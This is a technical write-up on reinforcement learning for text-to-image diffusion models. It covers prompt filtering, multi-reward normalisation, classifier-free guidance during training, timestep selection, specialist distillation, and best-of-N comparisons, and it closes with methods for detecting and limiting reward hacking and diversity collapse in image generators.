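After choosing an algorithm, a developer still has to pick the prompts, combine the rewards, and decide whether to use guidance and which timesteps to train. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL (June 2026) is a useful example because Xu and colleagues describe what went wrong with some of the alternatives. They trained all the model's weights on several rewards at once, for both generating and editing images.

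### Prompts that divide the group

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If every image for a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the compute spent on the group is wasted. Suppose a reward is 1 for a correctly spelled sign and 0 for a misspelled one, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. A group of $G$ images contains both successes and failures with probability

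$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G .$$

If each image succeeds with probability $p$, a group of 24 images contains both successes and failures 38% of the time at $p=0.02$, almost 100% at $p=0.5$ and 21% at $p=0.99$. For prompts the model almost always fails or almost always gets right, most groups therefore have identical rewards and provide no learning signal.

When rewards are continuous and a prompt's images get nearly equal scores, dividing by the group's spread amplifies noise in the scorer.

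Before training, Xu and colleagues use the base model to make a group of images for each candidate prompt, score them with the reward models, and keep the prompt only if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than a set threshold. A noisy scorer can also produce a wide range, so it helps to look at the highest- and lowest-scoring images for a few dozen of the retained prompts. If people can't tell which is which, the threshold is too low or the scorer is too unreliable.

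A prompt filter applied only once goes out of date as the model improves. For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues analyse the rewards throughout the run and drop prompts, or give them less weight, when they have become too easy, stay too hard or produce little variance in reward.

The content of the prompts matters as well. Ban and colleagues collected prompts from real users and used Gemini to filter out editing requests and prompts that were very short, not in English or dependent on obscure names. A run on 100,000 unfiltered prompts scored 3.6 points lower in Gemini's evaluation than a run on 10,000 filtered ones. Discarding short prompts suits their system, which expands each request before generating an image.

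### APT: writing prompts from the model's failures

A filter can choose only among prompts that somebody has already written. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, automate the writing as well. Before training, language models build a test set of 2,609 prompts about people, animals, food, lettering and other subjects, each with up to ten yes-or-no checks. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The generator draws one image for each of 120 randomly chosen test prompts.
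2. GPT-4.1-mini answers the checks for each image.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the results, looks for recurring failures and writes 480 new training prompts. Most target weak skills, and the rest cover skills the generator already has.
4. The generator trains on these prompts for 20 steps, with the share of checks passed as the reward.

A run of 400 steps has 20 rounds and uses about 9,600 prompts. The team compared APT with a fixed set of prompts that the developers of Lens had curated by hand, using the same number of prompts and the same kind of reward. The scores below average five benchmarks, mostly of prompt adherence and text rendering, on a scale of 0 to 100:

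| Generator | Before | Fixed prompts | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 57.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 48.3 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 47.1 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| LongCat-Image | 55.9 | 64.1 | 67.7 |

APT outperformed the fixed prompts in all four cases, but the fixed prompts produced most of the gain for every generator except FLUX.1-dev. About three quarters of APT's lead on FLUX.1-dev came from one benchmark of text in images, where word accuracy was 51% with APT and 31% with the fixed prompts. On Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, APT raised the GenEval score from 0.781 to 0.815, and the fixed prompts raised it to 0.806.

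Repeating the diagnosis seems to matter less than you would expect from the method's name. When Zhang and colleagues diagnosed Lens only at the start and used that report to generate all later prompts, the average was 70.3, one point lower than with repeated diagnosis. Training only on the hardest skills gave 70.6. Each generator also had a better average when trained on its own prompts than on those written for the others, though by small margins (61.4 for Lens, against 58.9 to 60.9 with borrowed prompts, on three benchmarks). Differences this small could be random variation between runs.

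GPT-4.1-mini supplies both the diagnosis and the reward, so APT will not correct a fault that GPT-4.1-mini fails to detect. The loop adds little overhead, since each round needs only 120 extra images. A developer with a good fixed prompt set could reasonably start with it and write new prompts when progress on a particular skill stalls.

### Combining several rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, shows that the obvious way to combine rewards, adding them up and computing one advantage from the total, loses information. Suppose two answers to a question are scored with two yes-or-no rewards. The answers get the same advantages whether their totals are 1 and 0 or 2 and 0, because dividing by the group's spread removes the size of the gap. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which doubles the advantages when the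 totals are 2 and 0.

Xu and colleagues adopted this idea. If $r_{k,i}$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives image $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the images for one prompt.

Separate normalisation also stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger. Suppose four images get aesthetic scores of 3.1, 3.5, 3.9 and 4.3, and pass 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 of the checks for prompt adherence:

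| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Adherence score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Raw sum | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Advantage from the raw sum | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Normalised separately, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised separately, 0.7 on adherence | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.54 |

The raw sum gives the same advantages as the aesthetic score alone, so training would favour the image that ignores most of the prompt. If the rewards are normalised separately and weighted equally, they cancel out. That is reasonable when two equally important rewards rank the images in opposite orders, but the model then learns nothing from the group. Giving prompt adherence more weight makes training favour the first image.

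The right reward weights depend on the prompt. Xu and colleagues sort prompts into categories such as portraits, landscapes and typography, and give each category its own weights. They weight the portrait reward more heavily for portraits, and prompt adherence more heavily for typography.

Reward weights don't always have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one even if it has a low weight. They got better results by counting the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. For images, a developer could count the aesthetic score only when all the requested objects are present.

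Running several reward models also takes time. Xu's team runs them on separate servers, which score finished images while the generator makes more, so scoring adds almost no waiting time.

### Preference and rubric rewards on FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

Ban and colleagues (October 2026) test these choices in more detail on the public generators FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. Their rewards come from a preference scorer and two sets of yes-or-no questions, one about requested content and one about unrequested additions. Unlike Qwen's team, they normalise each reward over the whole batch, which avoids amplifying noise within a group, and weight all the rewards equally.

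A language model decides which prompts are strict enough for the questions about additions. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time.

After a first run on FLUX.2, the team examined 205 failures and found that the model repeatedly added garbled text nobody had requested and drifted towards photographs when prompted for an illustration. For a second run, they used a VLM to check images for these faults. If it found one, a positive preference score became zero and a negative score stayed the same. Images without the faults got no extra reward, so the model couldn't gain reward merely by passing the check. The team then averaged the weights from the two runs to produce the final model.

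These are the main settings:

| | FLUX.2 [dev] | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Algorithm | DiffusionNFT | DiffusionNFT |
| Images per update | 48 prompts × 24 | 48 prompts × 24 |
| Updates | 150 | 150 |
| Rollouts | 10 steps at 512 pixels | 10 steps at 512 pixels |
| Guidance scale in rollouts | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 32 |
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ |
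| Weight of the divergence penalty | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| GPUs | 32 | 64 |

At 48 prompts per update, 150 updates use 7,200 prompts, less than one pass through the 10,000 in the training set. A much smaller set may be enough. With PickScore as the preference reward, a model trained with the full procedure on 1,000 prompts won 61.5% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2, while one trained on all 10,000 won 62.6%.

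The next table gives win rates for alternative designs on FLUX.2, again measured against the original model with Gemini as the judge. The team adopted the second option in each row.

| Design choice | Arena scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about additions: all prompts → strict prompts only | 60.5% → 64.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% |
| Fault detectors: all prompts → relevant prompts only | 55.9% → 63.5% | 57.0% → 57.1% |
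| Detector result: extra reward → veto | 52.6% → 63.5% | 41.9% → 57.1% |
| Averaged weights: same run → two different runs | 64.4% → 66.0% | 56.1% → 62.6% |

The veto has the clearest advantage, with gains of 11 and 15 points. Smaller differences are less reliable because each figure comes from a single run, and the team picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts it reports results on. The detectors did not raise the win rate by themselves (63.5% with them, 64.2% without). They helped when the team averaged the two runs, which had failed on mostly different prompts.

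On Ideogram 4, every run also included a reward for correct lettering. Preference and lettering alone gave a win rate of 26.6%, so tuning made the model much worse. Adding questions about requested content raised the win rate to 40.1%, and adding the questions about unrequested additions raised it to 55.3%. An incomplete set of rewards can evidently do a strong generator a lot of harm. On Arena's public leaderboard, the tuned version scored 1224 ± 13 and the original 1204 ± 4, so this 20-point gain is much less certain than the 69-point gain for FLUX.2.

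### Guidance during training

Classifier-free guidance complicates reinforcement learning because its two predictions share the same weights. The derivative of the guided prediction with respect to those weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \hat v = w\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (w-1)\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing).$$

At a guidance scale of $w=4$, the prompted prediction gets four times its usual gradient, and the unprompted one gets three times its usual gradient with the opposite sign. Training could then raise the reward partly by making the unprompted prediction worse.

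Xu and colleagues tried three arrangements:

| Guidance | Result |
|---|---|
| In rollouts and in the training loss | Severe instability, and eventually incoherent images |
| In neither | Rising rewards, but a gradual loss of artistic styles and of the ability to draw well-known celebrities |
| In rollouts only | Stable training, with styles and knowledge preserved |

They chose guidance in rollouts only. The reward models then see coherent images, while the loss trains only the prompted prediction.

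For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues instead left guidance out of the whole reinforcement learning stage. They wanted to save compute and to train on images from the same distribution that the loss trains. They report that unguided images soon came much closer to guided ones. Users can still turn guidance on after training.

The models' starting points may explain the difference. Krea 2 had already been through two rounds of preference training, which may have made its unguided images good enough to learn from. Xu and colleagues say that their base model relies on guidance to reproduce what it has learned. If its unguided images rarely resemble a celebrity, the rewards can't reinforce the likeness, and other changes to the weights may gradually erase it.

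StepFun's experience with NextStep-1.1 gives some support to Krea's concern about mismatched distributions. StepFun traced its unstable first run partly to training on images that no longer matched the current model, and fixed it by training strictly on-policy, using only images from the model being updated. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, strictly on-policy training matched or slightly beat Flow-GRPO, with a PickScore of 23.66 against 23.31. But NextStep-1.1 generates images autoregressively, which according to StepFun amplifies such mismatches.

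Neither Qwen's nor Krea's team gives figures for its comparison of guidance settings, and Qwen's evidence is sample images for four prompts. A developer can begin by generating a few hundred images without guidance. If many of them already satisfy the prompt, training without guidance is simpler and takes less compute. If few do, guided rollouts are safer. Either way, testing on a fixed set of prompts for unusual styles and famous people would reveal the decline in ability that Qwen's model suffered even as its rewards rose.

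### Which timesteps to train

Qwen's rollouts take 40 steps. When Xu and colleagues trained on all of them, the model learned to exploit the reward models and its images deteriorated within a few iterations. They therefore train on a subset, mostly early, high-noise steps. These steps determine the layout and main objects, which the team considers harder to exploit. Late steps mostly change texture, where a reward model may favour sharpening or stronger colours that people dislike.

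*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides independent evidence that early steps matter most for prompt adherence. For 33 prompts where tuning had helped a lot, Bhatnagar split the steps of generating each image between the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version tuned with Flow-GRPO. When the tuned model took the first 8 of 40 steps and the original took the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, only 30% remained. The noise level is still about 0.92 after 8 steps, so most of the tuned model's contribution came while the image was almost pure noise.

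Other methods work best at low noise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that takes the generator's estimate of the finished image partway through sampling, improves it slightly using the reward model's gradient, and trains on the result as the target. At high noise the estimate is too blurry for a reward model to score accurately, so the method trains on late steps. Qwen's method doesn't have this constraint because it scores only finished images. The self-distillation method beat the other methods tested in all 20 combinations of generator and reward, though some of those results came from a separate version of it.

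Training on nearly all timesteps doesn't always fail quickly. Ban and colleagues used 99% of them for 150 updates and still improved FLUX.2, although some text became garbled and images drifted towards photographs. Emphasising high noise is a sensible starting point when the main goal is correct content. For texture, a developer will probably also need some late, low-noise steps, and should check the images often.

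### Joining a generation and an editing specialist

Training a model to generate images can make it worse at editing them, and vice versa. Xu and colleagues therefore train two specialist copies of the model, one on the generation rewards and one on rewards for following editing instructions and preserving faces. They then train a third copy, the student, to imitate both, a method they call on-policy distillation.

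The student starts from the base model and generates an image for a prompt in $N$ steps. At each noisy latent $x_{t_n}$ along the way, the specialist for that task, $v_{\text{teacher}}$, makes its own prediction. The loss is the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\big\|^2 .$$

"On-policy" means that the student samples the latents it trains on. If it trained only on the specialist's latents, a small error early in sampling could lead to latents unlike any it had trained on. On-policy training teaches the student how the specialist would continue from the student's own errors.

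The team justifies the loss with a bound on the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which measures how far one would have to move the student's images to turn them into the teacher's:

$$W_2 \le \Big(\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{teacher}}\|^2\,dt\Big)^{1/2} \exp\Big(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt\Big).$$

$L_t$ limits how sharply the teacher's prediction can change between neighbouring latents. If the student matches the teacher everywhere along its path, the bound is zero and the two make the same images. But the exponential can be very large (148 if $L_t$ averages 5), so the bound is a poor estimate of the damage a small mismatch does.

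Distillation needs no reward models, and only the specialist in use has to occupy GPU memory. It can also build guidance into the student, which learns to match the specialist's guided predictions in a single pass.

As an alternative to distillation, Xu and colleagues trained one model on both tasks with all the rewards together. It improved on the base model, but they found that the distilled student produced sharper images, followed prompts more faithfully and preserved faces better. They support this with sample images rather than measurements. The comparison may also favour the student because it drew on two specialist training runs. For a developer who needs both tasks, one mixed run is simpler and worth trying first. Distillation makes more sense if the mixed run improves one task but worsens the other.

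### Results of Qwen's run

On Qwen-Image-Bench, the overall score rose from 55.23 before reinforcement learning to 57.84 after reinforcement learning and distillation. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 64.69, the highest in the same comparison. The Qwen team built the benchmark and trained its judge model on more than 130,000 images labeled by 80 professional artists.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
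| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 |
| Prompt adherence | 57.64 | 59.28 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 |

Aesthetics and adherence improved least, although two of the three generation rewards target them directly. The gains therefore extended beyond the qualities the rewards were named for, but the table doesn't show which part of the procedure produced them.

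Public votes are stronger evidence because neither the team nor its judge model chose the winners. In the public arena, the rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for generation and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. The generation rating rose in all eight categories, with a gain of 91 points in photorealism.

### Reinforcement learning against the best of N

A developer can also leave the generator as it is, draw $N$ images for each prompt and keep the best. Bhatnagar compared this with reinforcement learning, using the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was trained on the GenEval reward. He wrote 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter VLM picked the best of 16 images from the original model.

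The picked image was correct for 58.8% of prompts, against 68.0% for a single image from the tuned model. This test counted an image as correct only if an object detector and a second VLM both accepted it. People judged 70.4% of the picked images and 75.9% of the tuned model's images correct, which is a smaller gap. In a second check on new images, people found a gap of 6.5 points.

The average combines very different results for two kinds of prompt. People found the two methods about equal on the 319 prompts that did not specify a position, but the tuned model led by 37 points on the 79 that did, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". For these position prompts, the original model often produced no correct image to pick. When a person looked through eight of its images, at least one was correct for 52% of the prompts, while a single image from the tuned model was correct for 92%.

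With up to 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not, and the original solved 3 that the tuned model did not. With 1,024 tries, the original solved 10 of the 20 it had missed. This partly fits the theory that tuning changes the probabilities of images the original model can already make. For the other ten prompts, the original may have needed more tries or may be unable to draw a correct image.

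Because all of these prompts follow the templates used in the model's training, they favour reinforcement learning. The judging also covered only whether the content was correct. With FLUX.1-dev, the gap was similar, at 8.1 points, according to the two automatic judges.

The cheaper method depends on how many images people will request. Picking the best of 16 takes 28.7 seconds on an A100 GPU, against 1.75 seconds for one image from the tuned model. If training takes $H$ GPU-hours, it pays for itself after

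$$\frac{3600\,H}{28.7-1.75}$$

prompts. Flow-GRPO's roughly 2,000 GPU-hours pay off after about 267,000 prompts. A newer method that needs about 90 hours on faster H100 GPUs would break even after about 36,000, if each of those hours counts as three on an A100.

It makes sense for a small service whose users rarely specify where objects should go to pick the best of several images. A large service, or one that needs reliable layouts, has good reason to train the model. It can also combine the two methods. Picking the best of 16 images from the tuned model raised accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%.

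## Detecting and limiting reward hacking and loss of diversity

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but makes the images worse by the standard the reward is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually develops. Early in training, higher scores go with better outputs. Later, strong optimisation leads the model to produce outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the scores for these outputs no longer reflect quality. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a reward as hackable if maximising it can produce a model that is worse, by the true standard, than the one training started from.

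Loss of diversity often accompanies reward hacking but must be measured separately, because a model's images can each look good and still all look alike.

### How the failures look

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro on different rewards for about 3,000 steps while tracking eight scores. Training on the preference scorer HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while composition scores fell. The scores in that run collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on an object detector, or on a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt, produced plain scenes with centred objects, and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

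Structural defects appeared under every reward. The team shows warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Flow models fail in similar ways. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on spelling alone and got correctly spelled signs, but the pictures were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained the same model on GenEval alone and got the right objects but no background. They think hacking is typically worse with such checkable rewards than with preference scorers. That makes sense, since nothing outside a detector's boxes raises the score.

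To find out why the defects persist, Hong's team collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a visible defect, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. A tie counts as half:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
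| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The margin of error is about 7 points, so HPSv2 did no better than chance, and the Aesthetic Score seems to give the defective image a higher score. Training a generator on either score would not discourage defects such as a sixth finger.

ArtifactReward is the team's own scorer. It asks an unmodified 7-billion-parameter VLM whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is the probability of "no":

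$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

Only the wording of the question changes. The team started with a one-line question and about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model looked at images the VLM had misjudged and rewrote the question, and the best versions went on to the next round. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles. (The accuracy of 0.80 would be too optimistic if any of the test pairs had also served to tune the question.)

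Adding ArtifactReward to the training rewards improved realism on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o scores the images. For the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. The larger model's drop with HPSv2 alone meets the formal test for reward hacking on this measure. Realism for the 1-billion-parameter version rose from 0.36 to 0.45 with HPSv2 alone, probably because it started so low, and to 0.58 with both rewards. Adding ArtifactReward lowered aesthetic scores by 0.06 to 0.07, which the team attributes to less exaggerated colour. On a second benchmark, the smaller model's total score rose by only 1 to 3%. AI judges gave all these scores, so a blind comparison by people would be stronger evidence.

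### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure is the average distance between images for one prompt. A pretrained vision network turns each of $n$ images into a feature vector $e_i$, and

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}\right).$$

The Vendi score instead estimates how many distinct images the set contains. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all pairs, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

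$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

It is 1 if all the images are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common.

Average distance and the Vendi score can disagree. Suppose one generator makes 24 images of "a dog" that consist of 12 copies each of two entirely different pictures, while another makes 24 images in which every pair differs by 0.52. The average distance is 0.52 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 9.6 for the second, which is much closer to what a user would notice. Neither measure distinguishes useful variety from broken images, which also differ from each other, so a diversity score means little without a quality score.

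General features may also miss a particular kind of sameness, such as a single colour palette. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built DivGenBench, with 3,200 prompts and four separate measures:

- For faces, the average similarity between face-recognition vectors.
- For style, how many different real paintings turn up as nearest neighbours of the generated ones, relative to the same count for held-out real paintings.
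- For layout, one minus the average overlap of the objects' boxes across images for the same prompt.
- For tone, the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

Most of these prompts specify the intended variation, such as Rococo or dim light. A low score therefore often means both that the images look alike and that the model did not follow part of the prompt.

### How much tuning narrows the images

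Chen's team uses the term preference mode collapse for a generator that converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on a later version of HPSv2 with several algorithms:

| | Original model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face similarity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 |
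| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the style coverage and more than half of the tonal variety in 300 steps. SRPO, which trains with reward gradients, mostly kept its variety. But it ran for only 20 steps and ended with a lower HPSv2 score than the original model, so it may have kept its variety only because it optimised the reward less.

Twenty evaluators chose which of five models best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

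Rewards that don't measure aesthetic preference also reduce diversity. In the *GARDO* experiments, training on GenEval without a divergence penalty lowered the average distance between images from 21.8 to 15.6 (on a scale where 100 means unrelated features), and training on spelling lowered it to 18.2.

### Hacking or average taste

A generator's images can come to look alike without the generator exploiting a mistake in the scorer. Even if the scorer has learned people's average taste correctly, training with a weak divergence penalty can turn a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split among images.

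The prompt helps to show whether a model is hacking the reward or producing what most raters prefer. Chen and colleagues show an oily, overworked image generated from a minimalist prompt. The scorer rated it high but a person rated it low, which is hacking. So are bright images when the prompt asked for dim light, and merged limbs, which no group of raters wants. GenEval also fell from 0.66 to 0.52 in both the DanceGRPO and the Flow-GRPO run, so those models had lost more than variety. But if a prompt asks only for "a portrait of a woman" and the model draws the same pretty face every time, each image may be what most raters would have picked.

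People who compare single images can't detect a loss of diversity, because they see only one image from each model. A better test is to have them compare single images and then grids of eight images from each model for the same prompt. If the tuned model wins with single images but loses with grids, it has probably learned an average taste too well. If it loses both comparisons, reward hacking is more likely.

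The published collapses from training on HPSv2 alone look mostly like reward hacking, but averaging could play a larger role in finished products. Lee and colleagues, who developed Krea 2, think that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks as the field optimised for reliability. A more accurate scorer would reduce hacking but not averaging.

### Divergence penalties and early stopping

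A divergence penalty requires an extra pass through the reference model during training and slows the rise in reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, the model scored 0.81 with the penalty and 0.94 without it. But the penalty kept diversity at 21.7 instead of letting it fall to 15.9, and the images scored 10.2 instead of 6.9 on HPSv3, which was not used in training.

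That comparison trains both models for the same number of steps, so the penalised model may look better partly because it has optimised the reward less. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty at about the same reward and saw similar hacking in both. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. They judged the hacking by eye rather than measuring it, but a developer who adds a penalty and then trains until the model reaches the same reward as it would without one should expect the same faults to return.

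Early stopping requires only storage for checkpoints, but it gives up any real improvement from further training. It doesn't fix the reward, and it works only if someone notices the decline in time. Liang's team still recommends it as a safeguard, because shortcuts eventually dominated even their runs with several rewards.

### More rewards and defect detectors

A second reward helps if it penalises the shortcut that the first one encourages. When Liang's team added HPSv2.1 to the GenEval reward, the model generated backgrounds again and still included the requested objects. In Chen's experiments, adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 raised the style coverage of Flow-GRPO from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the original model's 0.179.

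The cost is slower progress on each reward. With GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 300 iterations on GenEval alone reached 0.96 in Liang's tests, and 300 iterations on three rewards reached 0.77. (Only a third of the prompts in the joint run came from GenEval, which accounts for some of the difference.)

Adding more rewards doesn't help with defects that all of them miss. Lee and colleagues found that a model rewarded for both aesthetics and prompt adherence still produced extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text, so they trained a separate reward model for such defects. Hong's ArtifactReward takes less work, requiring about a day of labelling and one more VLM pass per image. A team should label defects from its own generator, since Hong's examples come from an older and weaker one.

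Another approach is to correct the scorer. Chen's team noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for glossy images. Their method, D²-Align, first freezes the generator and learns a vector that shifts the scorer's text features in a similar way. It then trains the generator on the shifted reward. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above the original model, and people chose its images as the best of five 48% of the time. Learning the vector took 3,000 steps, while tuning the generator took only 20. The published version relies on a scorer like CLIP that compares text and image vectors, so it would need changes to work with a VLM that answers in words.

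### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

*GARDO* applies the divergence penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If the training reward measures spelling, an image that beats 90% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$, which suggests that the model raised the spelling score by making the image uglier. Penalising the roughly 10% of images with the highest values was enough in the paper's experiments.

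When the model has moved a set distance from the reference model, or after a set number of steps, the current model becomes the new reference. This lets training continue, but nothing then limits the total distance from the original model.

For diversity, *GARDO* multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance $d_i$ to the most similar image in its group:

$$A_i' = \begin{cases} d_i\,A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

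A good image unlike the others in its group therefore gets more weight than one of five near-copies, while a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. Typical distances are well below 1, so the formula as written also shrinks all positive advantages relative to negative ones. Developers who use it may want to rescale $d_i$ to average 1.

These are the results after 2,000 steps on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

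| | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| *GARDO* without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| *GARDO* | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

This is stronger evidence than the usual comparison, because *GARDO* and the run without a penalty reached the same GenEval score. Some hacking probably remained, since *GARDO*'s HPSv3 score was still below the original model's. The gate may also miss structural defects, because Aesthetic Score, one of its companion scorers, rated the defective image higher in most of Hong's pairs. Replacing that scorer with a defect detector seems an obvious improvement to try.

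Krea's team saw the same loss of variety in the language model that rewrites users' prompts. A rewriter trained on image rewards can settle on one safe style for every request, so the team also rewarded it for differences between the images that a group of its rewrites produced. When they reduced the weight of this reward over time, variety collapsed once the weight became too small, so they kept the reward active throughout training. They give no figures, but the result fits the theory that the pull towards the highest-scoring style lasts as long as training does. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO for prompt rewriting that aims to produce outputs in proportion to their reward, and reports more varied prompts and images than ordinary GRPO.

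### Pareto methods and mixed weights

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute part of reward hacking to using the same target score for every prompt. The best possible picture of a plain grey wall may never score as high as an ordinary picture of a sunset, so pushing both towards the same score encourages the model to exploit flaws in the reward on the wall prompt. Before training, the team generates 50 images per prompt and keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier for their own prompt.

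The evaluation uses two rates: the joint domination rate, which is the share of images that beat the original model's on every reward, and the joint collapse rate, which is the share that lose on every reward. With four unrelated rewards and no real change, both would be about 6%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the method had a domination rate of 17.1% and a collapse rate of 2.4%, compared with 13.7% and 4.1% for the best run on a single reward. Human experts preferred its images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons and to those of the best single-reward run in 61%. Preparing the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time. The method needs differentiable rewards, so it can't use spelling checks or detectors.

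Mixing weights requires no training at all. If $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights before reinforcement learning and $\theta$ the weights after it, the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}), \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

With LoRA, mixing only requires multiplying the added weights by $\alpha$. A developer can generate test images at a few values of $\alpha$ and choose the largest one that produces no visible faults. Mixing weakens good changes as well as bad ones, and none of the comparisons above includes it. Ba's team tested a related method, averaging four LoRAs that had each been trained on a different reward, and at most 11.2% of the resulting images improved on all four rewards. I'd treat mixing as a last adjustment to a model that is already nearly good.

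### Monitoring a run

The average training reward can't reveal hacking, because hacking raises it. Ba's team shows what other scores can reveal in a run that trained only on CLIP. The figures are percentage changes from the original model:

| Scorer | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (training reward) | 0.0 | +3.4 | +6.6 | +7.3 |
| ICT (prompt adherence) | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.5 | +6.2 |
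| HPS (preference) | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| HP (preference) | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −4.4 |

ICT kept rising because it measures much the same thing as CLIP. A developer watching only those two scores would have thought the run was healthy. The best time to stop training was around step 200, before the preference scores fell.

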